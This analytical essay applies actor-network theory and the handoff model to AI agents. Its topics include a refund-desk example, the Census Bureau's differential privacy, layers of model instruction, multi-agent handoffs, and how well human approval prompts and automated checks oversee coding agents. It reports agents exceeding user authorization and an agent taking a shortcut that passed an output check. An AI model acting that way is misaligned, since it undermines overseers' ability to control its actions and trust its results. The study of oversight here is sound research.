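Before the deployment, the most common route at the refund desk connected a customer, the policy, the clerk and the payment software. In the next version, the customer and the payment software remain, but the agent replaces the clerk and the instructions replace the policy. The drawing makes the second replacement hard to overlook. People in the shop may not have noticed it, since they would say the policy hasn't changed.

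Spinuzzi (2003), in *Reading:: Social Studies of Science v22 (1993)*, points out that if a group of elements stays together through successive drawings, the analyst can treat it as a single unit, or "black box". After a year, people in the shop might say "the refund system" to mean the agent, its instructions and the payment software together. An analyst who has kept the earlier drawings can still separate these parts and ask who writes the instructions.

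But the graphs have serious weaknesses as measurements. Spinuzzi complains that Latour and his coauthors gave no guidelines for coding a narrative, so two analysts could draw the same events differently. James Scott, a commentator in the same journal issue, had used the graphs himself and supplied some of the missing detail, but he objected that the method offers no way to choose which texts to analyse. Two other commentators, Bernard Carlson and Michael Gorman, added that many such texts are after-the-fact reconstructions, often dubious ones.

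As a reviewer, Carlson had also challenged the idea that the longer network wins. American Bell was a fairly small company, yet it beat Western Union with a few unassailable patents. Latour and colleagues replied that the longer network did win, because the patents allied American Bell with the whole legal system. Spinuzzi calls this an escape hatch, since a critic could just as easily find more networks behind Western Union, and he sees no way to count the elements of a network. He is right, and the same problem would affect any claim that an agent had made the shop's network "longer".

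A graph of the whole refund desk would also include the clerk in both versions, although the number of requests she handles fell from 900 to 50. A person's presence in the graph is a poor guide to how much of the work they do. The drawings are better for finding substitutions than for measuring them, so an investigator should write the number of cases beside each route.

### The handoff model

The refund table has a row for who words the rule only because someone thought to include it. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2020) offer a more systematic set of questions for cases where one type of component takes over from another, such as when AI takes over a task from people. They reject the assumption that replacing a component with another that does the same job leaves a system's ethics and politics unchanged.

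Mulligan and Nissenbaum's model has five elements. The analyst describes the system's function and how the system performs it, lists the human and technical components, and identifies where the components act on one another and by what mode. A speed bump and a police officer, for example, act on drivers by different modes. The last element is the trigger, meaning whatever prompted the change. Mulligan and Nissenbaum applied the model to mobile phones, where passcodes and then biometric checks took over access control. They found that the roles of developers and users shifted, along with the threats to privacy.

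Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024) applied the handoff lens to the US Census Bureau in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*. The Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential, so it alters the data before publishing them. Until 2010 its statisticians did this mainly by swapping records between places and suppressing some tables. For the 2020 census the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that computer scientists had published in 2006. It met this definition by adding random noise to the counts.

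In its basic form, the definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A publishing method M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible published results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's answers can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε (epsilon) is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an outsider learns almost nothing about the person. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and if ε is 10, it is about 22,000. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the counts less accurate. The mathematics doesn't determine the value of ε, so somebody has to choose it.

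Abdu and colleagues name three triggers. The first was the invention of differential privacy. The second was growing evidence that outsiders could identify people in published data. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to identify almost 90% of respondents to the 1990 census, and the Bureau later attacked its own published statistics and concluded that the threat was credible. The third was a wave of enthusiasm for solving public problems with computing, as shown, they argue, by the founding of organizations such as Code for America. The Bureau's own documents directly support the first two triggers, but the evidence for the third is mostly that it happened around the same time.

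Adding noise was only one of the changes to the components. Random noise can produce negative or fractional populations, such as −48.12 people, so the Bureau added a step called post-processing, which turns them into whole numbers of zero or more. It also published fewer counts exactly as collected. In 2010 these had included the total population of each of the more than 11 million census blocks, its smallest geographical units. In 2020 the Bureau altered the population counts of all areas smaller than a state. Computer scientists joined the statisticians, demographers and advocates who had worked on earlier censuses, and what these earlier experts knew was no longer enough to understand how the system worked.

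Swapping had relied on secrecy, since anyone who knew the details might reverse it. Only the Bureau's own experts could judge how well it had worked. Differential privacy provides a guarantee in advance that holds even if the method is public. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that the Bureau released the code it had used for a 2018 trial, including 62,572 lines of Python, but never released the details of the earlier techniques or their effect on accuracy. The Bureau also replaced many separate decisions about what to swap or suppress with a few abstract ones, above all the value of ε and how to divide it across the data.

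So only the function's name stayed the same. The Bureau had always protected confidentiality, but Abdu and colleagues argue that having a formal guarantee to point to also gave it plausible deniability against any future harm. Usefulness largely came to mean accuracy, which fits into a trade-off with ε, even though a tribal government and an economist might disagree about what is useful.

Outsiders could ask the Bureau to change the rule, but they had no say in whether it adopted differential privacy at all. The Bureau asked for comments, ran workshops and published six sets of demonstration data between 2018 and 2021, in which it applied the new method to the 2010 census. It said it chose the final ε in response to users' feedback, and that the value was "exponentially higher" than the one it had first proposed. The National Congress of American Indians asked the Bureau to leave state-level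 data for tribal areas unaltered, and the Bureau refused. Public debate concentrated on one parameter, and decisions such as this one got less attention.

More people could now see errors. Users at a workshop worked with the demonstration data and helped the Bureau discover that post-processing was introducing serious distortions, which they could hardly have done under the old secrecy. The Bureau then changed the system's structure. But it withheld the noisy counts from before post-processing, which outside specialists needed to evaluate the system. More than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for them in 2021. The Bureau at first turned down a formal request, partly because it feared confusing the public with more than one "true" dataset. It did not release a version, based on the 2010 data, until April 2023.

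The Bureau had a harder time answering for errors. Users had mostly treated earlier census tables as the truth. Once the Bureau explained that it altered the data, some lost trust in both the new figures and the old ones. Alabama sued in March 2021, alleging that the Bureau had "intentionally skewed" the data used to draw electoral districts.

The case is persuasive on the point Mulligan and Nissenbaum care most about, because a report that the Bureau had replaced one confidentiality method with a stronger one would have been accurate but left out most of what people fought over. The case is weaker as a comparison of the old and new arrangements. Abdu and colleagues used only public documents, and the details of swapping remain secret, so their account of the earlier arrangement is incomplete. Nobody outside the Bureau can determine whether the old method distorted data for small areas more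 than the new one does. The five elements also serve as a checklist, and a careful historian might have found the same things without it. To show that the model itself helps, several analysts would have to study the same case, some with the model and some without.

### Where tracing breaks

A company that buys an agent often knows little about how it works, since the supplier may keep the model's training and some of its instructions secret. The buyer may also refuse to show an investigator the rest. Outsiders can still learn something by submitting pairs of requests that differ in one detail and comparing the results. They can establish this way that a refund agent treats "opened" goods as used, but not who decided that or whether anyone did.

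Responsibility is especially hard to trace through a supply chain. Artz cites David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that organizations can each treat a harm as someone else's concern because each builds only part of the AI system. For the refund desk, the supplier could say the shop wrote the instructions, and the shop could say the model misread them. Someone tracing the change with access to only one company would hear only that company's account.

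Some AI use leaves no record at the workplace. If the clerk pastes her 50 difficult requests into a chatbot on her own phone, the decisions appear in the table as hers, even though another model largely made them. She has reason to hide this if the shop forbids it, and perhaps also if she fears it will make her seem replaceable. Confidential interviews can reveal some hidden use, but an investigator hired by the employer will probably hear about less of it.

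Logs begin when someone files a request, so they also leave out customers who gave up before filing because the agent's questions confused them. If 60 customers a week give up while faster service attracts 60 others, the total stays at 1,000 and doesn't reveal either change. To find the customers who gave up, the investigator would have to look outside the workflow, for example at orders that customers returned without claiming a refund.

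Products also change while researchers are studying them. Artz reports that in his own research he was adapting ready-made marketing and data science platforms in 2023, began building AI systems for anthropological work in 2024, and was directing several coding agents at once by 2026. Surveys he cites put the share of organizations using AI at 55% in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. A researcher who observes the refund desk for six months may therefore see several agents under one name. Recording the model and instruction versions with every case lets the researcher separate them afterwards, provided the supplier announces its updates. Even then, the period described in the "after" column may have ended before the study is published.

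The analyst's choices also affect the result. Artz ran three agents on the same set of interviews, each with a different theoretical orientation: business anthropology, STS and a critical approach concerned with power. He then had to judge which of their disagreements were real alternatives and combine the results. He regards this as a strength, and it may be one, but it also means that the same interviews supported different readings. Artz's procedure is also an example of a handoff, because agents did coding that a team of researchers might once have done.

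ANT has no rule for where a trace should end. *On recalling ANT* (Latour, 1999) describes the approach as a method for following how actors build their own world, more than as a theory of society. In a dialogue in *Reassembling the social* (Latour, 2005), a professor warns a student that ANT "says nothing about the shape of what is being described with it". Stopping when the participants bring up nobody new, which is one way to apply this, may leave out relevant actors. The clerk may not know that the model's supplier exists, and nobody at the desk is likely to mention a customer who gave up.

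A more practical way to limit the trace is to extend it one step at a time and include each new party only if it changes an answer to the questions about rules, errors and responsibility. The model's supplier belongs in the study because an update can make the agent interpret the same instructions differently, which changes the answer about who can alter the rule. Every refund also depends on the company that sells the supplier its electricity, but adding that company changes none of the answers. Investigators could still disagree about closer cases, such as the bank that processes the payments, so each should state where they stopped the trace and why.

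## What a language-model agent is given to do, and by whom

The shop's instructions explain only part of what the refund agent does, since an update from the model's supplier can change how the agent responds to them. Akrich's scripts came from designers with a particular use in mind, such as a household that would switch on a lamp and leave the plugs alone. A language model, an AI model that reads and produces text, will attempt a refund decision, a sonnet or a tax return. Schulz-Schaeffer (2026), in *Wie sich erlernte von designter Technik unterscheidet* (roughly, "how learned technology differs from designed technology"), argues that such models challenge established ideas about technical artifacts because nobody developed their main functions to solve particular problems.

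If so, an investigator who searches only the model for a script will find little. But a shop deploys the model as part of an agent, with instructions, tools and access to the shop's records, and people have built assumptions about customers and clerks into all of these. The idea of a script still applies to the agent as a whole, although the script now has several authors who may never have met.

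### The layers of instruction

The table separates six layers at which someone can shape the refund agent's conduct. The entries for the shop are invented.

| Layer | Example at the refund desk | Who writes it | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A tendency to believe a polite explanation | The model's developer, using text and ratings from many other people | The developer, by releasing a new version |
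| Developer's published principles | Tell customers the truth | The developer | The developer |
| Deployer's instructions | "Refuse refunds on opened goods" | The shop's analyst | The analyst and the manager |
| Permissions and tools | Can read orders and pay refunds up to $200 | The shop's administrator and the tools' makers | The administrator, within what the tools allow |
| Memory | A note that a customer returns goods often | The agent, or software that saves past conversations | Anyone with access to the notes, sometimes including the agent |
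| User's request | "The kettle leaks and I want my money back" | The customer | The customer, by asking again |

Training is the hardest layer to interpret. Developers adjust a model until its output resembles the examples and earns the ratings they want, so the model takes on the judgment of the people who wrote and rated the material. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) calls this "delegation", a term from actor-network theory (ANT). Few of those people were probably thinking about the specific problems a deployed agent would handle, such as a leaking kettle.

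Some developers also publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes how the October 2026 version divides authority. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Companies that build applications direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that both have set. When instructions conflict, those from the higher authority prevail. In an earlier version, OpenAI's own rules came first, the application builder's instructions second and the user's third (Maginative, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*).

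A model may not follow every principle its developer publishes. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). An analyst therefore still has to test an agent to learn how it behaves, because the Spec only describes how OpenAI wants it to behave.

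The October revision also retired much of the detailed style guidance and reorganized the rest around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Such judgment could help the customer who had to open the box to discover that the kettle leaked. But the change leaves an investigator with less guidance to read, because how an agent acts on a general value can be seen only when it handles a case.

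Instructions and permissions constrain an agent differently. An agent told to pay no more than $200 must interpret that instruction and may get it wrong, like a guest reading the hotel's sign by the exit. If the payment software rejects larger payments, the limit holds however the agent interprets its instructions, much as the Berlin key stays in the lock until the tenant relocks the door.

Memory is easy to overlook because the agent or its software can write it during use without anyone's approval. The revised Spec includes guidance on how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Suppose the refund agent saves the note "returns goods often" after a customer's fourth return, then refuses the fifth months later. The analyst would find nothing in the instructions to explain the refusal. To see which layer made the difference, she could rerun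 the request without the note, then with the note but different instructions. She would need to repeat each run several times because a model can answer the same request differently.

### Users who must write the script

Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, studied what people do at the last of these layers, the user's request. They argue that chatbots challenge the classic idea of a scripted artifact because they work "as if they scripted their own re-scripting by users". Users have to keep specifying what the machine is for. They use the term "configuration work" for the labour of making a general-purpose system usable for a particular job.

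This labour is hard to study because use is hidden, products change and each user sees different output. Alcaras and Ricci therefore set up what they call a studio, a regular meeting outside the workplace where participants brought their conversation logs and recollections. After individual interviews, participants worked through a 120-page printed workbook. Its exercises included annotating old conversations, comparing different models' answers to the same prompt and drawing the experience of pursuing a goal with a model. Participants discussed the results as a group, and at the end they read drafts of the findings and could contest them.

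The first group was eight final-year master's students at Sciences Po, an elite university in Paris, who were also doing internships, consulting or research. They met over seven months from September 2024. The study drew on 30 hours of meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of notes and more than 600 conversations with language models. Alcaras and Ricci identified four consequences for work from this material.

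Discretization means breaking work into units that the model can process. Alice, a legal intern, found that the model had trouble with a task she experienced as a single smooth action, even when she explained the whole task first. She had to break it into steps and go through them one at a time. Managers and engineers have long divided up other people's work before automating it, but Alice had to divide her own, and only after she had started using the model.

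Prompting, checking and correcting also added work, which Alcaras and Ricci call cluttering. Agnès, who had interned at an embassy, wrote detailed prompts because general questions produced many invented answers. But the more precise she tried to be, the more random the results seemed, and she could not tell how to influence them. Others gave up on careful prompts. Tobias liked to add "this is very important for my work", mainly because it let him believe he had made enough effort.

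Over the months, the students adjusted their expectations to the model's limits, a change the study calls attunement. Camille, who worked in litigation, compared the model to an intern who never learns. She said a real intern would revise an email five times without being told, whereas the model needed constant reminders. Charlotte asked ChatGPT for a short script before phone calls in English, her second language. She rarely used the script but felt calmer for having it, and she didn't have to tell a colleague that she needed one.

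The last consequence is desaturation, a loss of variety and engagement in the work. Constance, a research assistant in economics, came to rely on a model for all her coding. She was happy with the results but felt like "just an interface for code that's already been written". When she was learning to code without ChatGPT, every success had felt like an event.

A study of eight students can show that these experiences occur, but not how common they are, and Alcaras and Ricci do not claim that every worker will have them. They chose the students from dozens of applicants, paid them and gave them professional accounts with three AI companies. People who volunteer to examine their own AI use for seven months probably notice more friction than most people do. The exercises may also have added friction, since few internships require anyone to give the same prompt to several models. Alcaras and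 Ricci report similar observations from a group of mid-career artists and cultural workers and from a second group of students, but they systematically analysed only the first group of students.

The students also used chatbots rather than agents. An agent can divide a task into steps itself and keep notes between sessions, which would save Alice some of her dissecting and address part of Camille's complaint. At the refund desk, the analyst would do most of the configuring once, for the clerk and every customer. The clerk would have less work but would lose the chance to specify what the agent is for. How much of the study applies to agents depends on whether the people who work with an agent are also allowed to configure it.

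### Workarounds and repair

Configuration can also involve far more than wording a prompt. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project meant to let non-technical staff use Microsoft Copilot to ask questions about a staff development fund in ordinary language. The study is an autoethnography, in which a researcher analyses their own experience, and it draws on one team member's field notes and emails.

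The fund's transaction log was on course to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. The team member wrote a Python program that summarized the data in short reports, which a custom version of Copilot could then read. Whoever writes such a program decides which questions staff can use Copilot to answer, but that decision would not appear in a list of the agent's instructions. If the reports give only monthly totals, staff can't use Copilot to find out about a single payment.

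Dealing with organizational politics took more effort than programming. According to the team member, a manager known informally as an expert on IT tools had tried to steer an earlier project into a centrally managed system and, after failing, publicly questioned the team member's job title. A senior leader required the project to cost nothing and to go through central approval. The project stalled, and the team member turned to academics in other faculties and a research centre. Both managers might describe these events differently. Requiring central approval for new data tools can protect a manager's domain, as the team member suspected, but it can also protect staff records. Without the managers' accounts, the study is better evidence of how much negotiation the project took than of anyone's motives.

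Lee and colleagues see the workaround as part of completing an unfinished product, but acknowledge its costs. The program operated outside official governance, as a "shadow system". It also reinforced the dependence on technical skill that the project was supposed to end, because staff who no longer needed someone to query the log for them now needed someone to maintain the Python.

Suchman pointed out long before Copilot that seemingly independent machines depend on hidden repair, and the summary program is an example. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, quotes her more recent call for social scientists to challenge talk that mystifies AI's agency or treats AI as having no history. If the summary program's author left and the university renamed a column in the log, the program might stop, and Copilot could keep answering from an old report. If staff noticed the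 error, they would probably blame the AI.

### Work that comes back to people

Repair is mostly unplanned, but an organization can also design an agent to give people work, as when the refund agent sends the clerk 50 unclear requests a week. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), Baird and Maruping proposed a theory that covers delegation both from people to systems and from systems to people. They argue that research on information systems (IS) had treated software as a passive tool, while newer "agentic" systems can initiate action and take on tasks with ambiguous requirements. The theory's basic unit is a pair of one person and one system, each with endowments, preferences and roles. Delegation between them works through appraisal, distribution and coordination. At the refund desk, these would roughly mean judging who should handle a request, assigning it, and keeping the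 agent's and clerk's work consistent afterwards.

In Alenezi's (2026) summary of the theory, in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, agents return sub-decisions and exceptions to people. For example, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, describe breast cancer screening software from the company Vara that handles the mammograms it classifies with high certainty and refers the rest to a radiologist. According to research they cite, this division of work detected cancers and cleared healthy patients more accurately than either the software or a radiologist working alone. They also cite experiments in which AI delegated to people more successfully than people delegated to AI, because people misjudged their own abilities.

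An agent that returns its uncertain cases is probably safer than one that never does, but it returns only the cases in which it registers uncertainty, so none of the refund agent's 17 wrong refusals a week reached the clerk. Suppose the 50 cases it does return are the requests for which its confidence is below 80%. If the analyst raises that threshold to 90% and 200 requests fall below it, the clerk has four times as much work from the same customer requests. She may feel that the agent is giving her orders, but the extra work comes from the analyst's decision to raise the threshold.

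Baird and Maruping define delegation, as quoted by Guggenberger and colleagues, as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to another". This definition needs care because, if delegation transfers responsibility, assigning refunds to an agent appears to relieve the shop of responsibility for them, which no customer would accept. Latour's delegation moves only a task or a constraint, so a door hinge can receive it without becoming responsible for the outcome. A pair of delegator and agent is also too small a unit for the refund desk, because it leaves out the analyst who set the threshold and the customer who bears the error.

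### What gets lost between agents

Many products contain several agents. One may plan a job, another carry it out, and a third review the result, so an agent may receive its instructions from another agent. Liu's study of simulated agent organizations uses "handoff" to mean this passing of work between agents, a narrower sense than Mulligan and Nissenbaum's.

Three agents handling a refund request in sequence could wrongly refuse it even if each did its step competently. A customer writes that she opened the box, filled the kettle and found that it leaked. The first agent summarizes this as "item opened, customer unhappy". The second applies the rule about opened goods and refuses the refund. The third checks the refusal against the summary and the rule, finds it consistent with both, and approves it. The first summary left out the leak, and a reviewer that reads the same summary can't recover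 it.

Liu calls the cost of keeping information usable across such boundaries contextual transaction cost. It combines the computing time, the handoffs themselves, the detail lost in summaries, drift in meaning, the work of checking and the cost of governance. To measure how well an arrangement performs overall, Liu uses

collective efficiency = (quality × probability of success) / (1 + λ × cost),

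where λ sets how heavily costs count. A better answer can therefore score lower if it took much more coordination and checking to produce.

Each form of organization received all 8,000 simulated tasks, which varied in complexity, ambiguity, risk and how easily they could be divided or checked. The table compares six forms with the seventh, a single agent working alone.

| Form | How work moves | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in collective efficiency (points) |
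|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Through fixed steps in sequence | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Hierarchy | A manager agent divides tasks and combines results | −11.6 | −7.9 |
| Committee | Agents debate in free text | −24.0 | −12.7 |
| Market | Agents take on tasks under structured contracts | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Shared memory | Agents read and write a common record of task and evidence | +19.5 | +7.6 |
| Adaptive | A coordinator changes the form to suit the task | +23.2 | +11.4 |

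The single agent's efficiency averaged about 12.8, and the committee lost almost all of it. Agents that share a model and its errors can end up paraphrasing each other in a debate without adding independent evidence. Shared memory did better because agents could consult the original evidence instead of a summary of a summary, although Liu warns that an error in the common record can mislead everyone. Some coordination was worthwhile, since average efficiency rose from 18.2 in the quarter of cases with the lowest contextual cost to 19.5 in the next-lowest quarter, before falling to 8.7 and 1.6 in the two highest.

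These precise figures come from a simulation that Liu built. It assumes that ambiguity and interdependence raise the cost of moving information, and its efficiency formula subtracts that cost, so forms with many costly handoffs can be expected to score badly. The size of the gaps depends on such modeling choices.

Liu also tested only four of the forms with real language models, on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and literature synthesis. In 12 runs per form with small commercial models, the single agent succeeded every time and scored 81.4 for efficiency. Shared memory also succeeded every time and produced slightly better work (94.1 for quality against 92.0), but scored only 45.1 for efficiency. The adaptive form, which won in the simulation, scored 53.6 for efficiency. The pipeline failed twice. With two weaker open-source models, the single agent succeeded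 in four of eight runs and each of the other forms succeeded in five.

The real runs support the claim that handoffs are expensive, but not the simulation's ranking. The tasks may have been easy enough for one agent to manage, as Liu suggests, and stronger models might lose less in a summary or need fewer other agents. For a person who has to approve the final output, it is more useful to know how the detail about the leaking kettle was lost. She can catch that error only if she receives the customer's original message along with the recommendation.

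### How much of this is new

Older systems without language models already returned exceptions to people, so agentic systems are less of a break with passive tools than Baird and Maruping suggest. The regulator in Akrich's solar kits cut the current when it detected a low battery, and the household and the electrician had to deal with the result. On the Open Science Grid that Ribes and colleagues studied, an automated alert assigned a failed job to a person named Alex.

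In *Reassembling Agency* (2025), the sociologist Francis Lee draws on more than a decade of intermittent fieldwork in the biosciences to make a broader argument for continuity. He studies what he calls agencing, the work scientists do as they arrange and argue over the division of judgment between people and machines. He describes three styles of agencing, which can coexist in one laboratory.

In the "concentrated" style, researchers get to know a few specimens well and fear that algorithms will distort their data. One group studying how limbs regrow photographed each animal daily for weeks. In the "panoramic" style, researchers have too many samples to know individually, so they rely on algorithms to remove noise and make the samples comparable. In the "emergent" style, they prepare data in which a machine-learning model can find patterns by itself, and then test its predictions. A computer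 scientist told Lee that about 85% of machine-learning work is data work, though he admitted he was exaggerating a little. He also described a model built to detect depression in mothers' faces, which had grouped the images by actor as well as by expression.

Lee argues that the emergent style divides work much as epidemiology and quantitative sociology do, with some people collecting data in one place and others analysing it elsewhere, a pattern he traces to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century statistics. He also warns against underestimating the change, because intimate knowledge of a specimen is harder to gain when strangers collected it decades ago on another continent, and because new occupations such as professional data stewards have appeared. A laboratory that adopts a trained model also adopts choices that people made elsewhere, as does the shop that buys the model for its refund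 agent.

The argument is convincing about training and data, which Lee studied. It covers less of what an agent does after deployment, because a model that classifies images doesn't pay refunds or write instructions for another model. His three styles are also ideal types, deliberately simplified to bring out differences, and he doesn't measure how much judgment moved in any laboratory. The styles can be evidence that a division of work has precedents, but not that its effects will be the same.

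People can revise an agent's script more easily than an older artifact's. To change the plugs on Akrich's lighting kit, the manufacturer would have had to make new parts. Bypassing the regulator took an electrician, and the households knew about the change because they used it. The shop's analyst can replace "used" with "opened" in a minute, and the clerk's screen will look the same the next morning.

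## Human approval of agent actions

An organization worried about such silent changes can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. Several makers of coding agents have built this requirement into their products. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic has published figures on how users respond to these requests, and in August 2026 it shifted most of the decisions to software. An investigator can therefore trace how the job of checking each action passes from people to a program.

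### What the prompt demands

When an agent shows a command and waits for approval, it delegates a task to the user. To answer well, she has to work out what the command would do, compare that with what she asked for, and judge whether she could undo the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that one instruction sets off about ten actions on average. Some actions, such as reading a file, need no approval. If half of all actions do, a developer who gives 20 instructions in a day answers about 100 prompts.

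The approval prompt's script, in Akrich's sense, requires users to read the hundredth command as attentively as the first and to understand both, which many don't. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that raw command text lets technical users judge a request but typically not others. Even a programmer may not know what a request would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt revealed too little (a few reports involved both).

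A user who understands every command can still miss what several of them do together. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a temporary folder to run a test, and an hour later publishes the folder so that a colleague can see the results. Each request looks reasonable when it arrives, but together they expose the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that reviewers can find this kind of problem in a full log only if they are willing to reconstruct the sequence of actions.

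For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Because these volunteers were describing their own diligence, they probably paid less attention than they reported.

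### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts. It used the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users were accepting 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If 5 prompts in 1,000 concern a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer approves the other 995, or 99.5%. Users who approve 97% of prompts could either be clicking without looking or be reading carefully and finding little to object to.

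Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. People evidently do push back on questions they have views about. This is consistent with Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it (a model classified the decisions from transcripts). But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and few people have preferences about a command that lists files. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects both how carefully people review requests and what they prefer. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people accept.

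### From approving to interrupting

Some users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their Claude Code sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Latour would call this an anti-programme, meaning behavior that runs counter to what a design prescribes, although here the product permits it.

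Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that oversight changes form as users gain experience, from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In a separate survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards.

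Anthropic itself raises several doubts about this pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The product started everyone on manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had never chosen. Software is also unusually easy to test after the fact, so the pattern may not hold in law or medicine.

Anthropic's automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run, in which case the curve partly reflects which users stayed.

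The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is also small compared with the number of checks it is supposed to replace. At ten actions per turn, 100 turns contain about 1,000 actions. A user on manual approval might decide on several hundred of them, while an experienced user interrupts 9 turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* similarly reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. When users do interrupt, they are usually steering the work rather than responding to danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may still have averted harm.

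Agents now partly decide when a person should check their work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Like the refund agent, it asks only when it detects uncertainty.

Checking an agent's work afterwards is also difficult. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tested coding agents on data about fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the permitted tolerance, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. When the researchers went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, whose average happened to be close. Another system used five agents to answer one trivia question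 about presidents' birthplaces, and a reviewer would have had to read 7,230 words of messages to check its work.

Anthropic's reading is plausible for the quality of the work, which people can correct midway or afterwards, but less convincing for actions that nobody can undo. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can intervene, and requiring approval first was meant to prevent that.

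### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic then tested whether manual approval served that purpose. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study and worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved. Anthropic also tested its automated check on the same commands.

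The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
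| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 937 of the commands. Having these testers review the commands it let through would have raised that number to 943, with 110 still not stopped. People who saw only the rare doubtful case might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they were already approving about 83% of them early in the session. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their jobs, trusted the agent, failed to understand the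 command, or seen no reason to protect an environment that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility matters most for how far the result applies, because these testers, unlike a developer working on her own company's database, had nothing to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Developers at work are probably more attentive than the testers were, but they would have to be far more attentive for manual approval to be a dependable barrier.

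The 89% should be read alongside the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that the check then in use had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' real traffic. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user authorized. The sample is small and the version is older, but these cases are closer to everyday problems than a planted command is. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the check was "arguably a regression".

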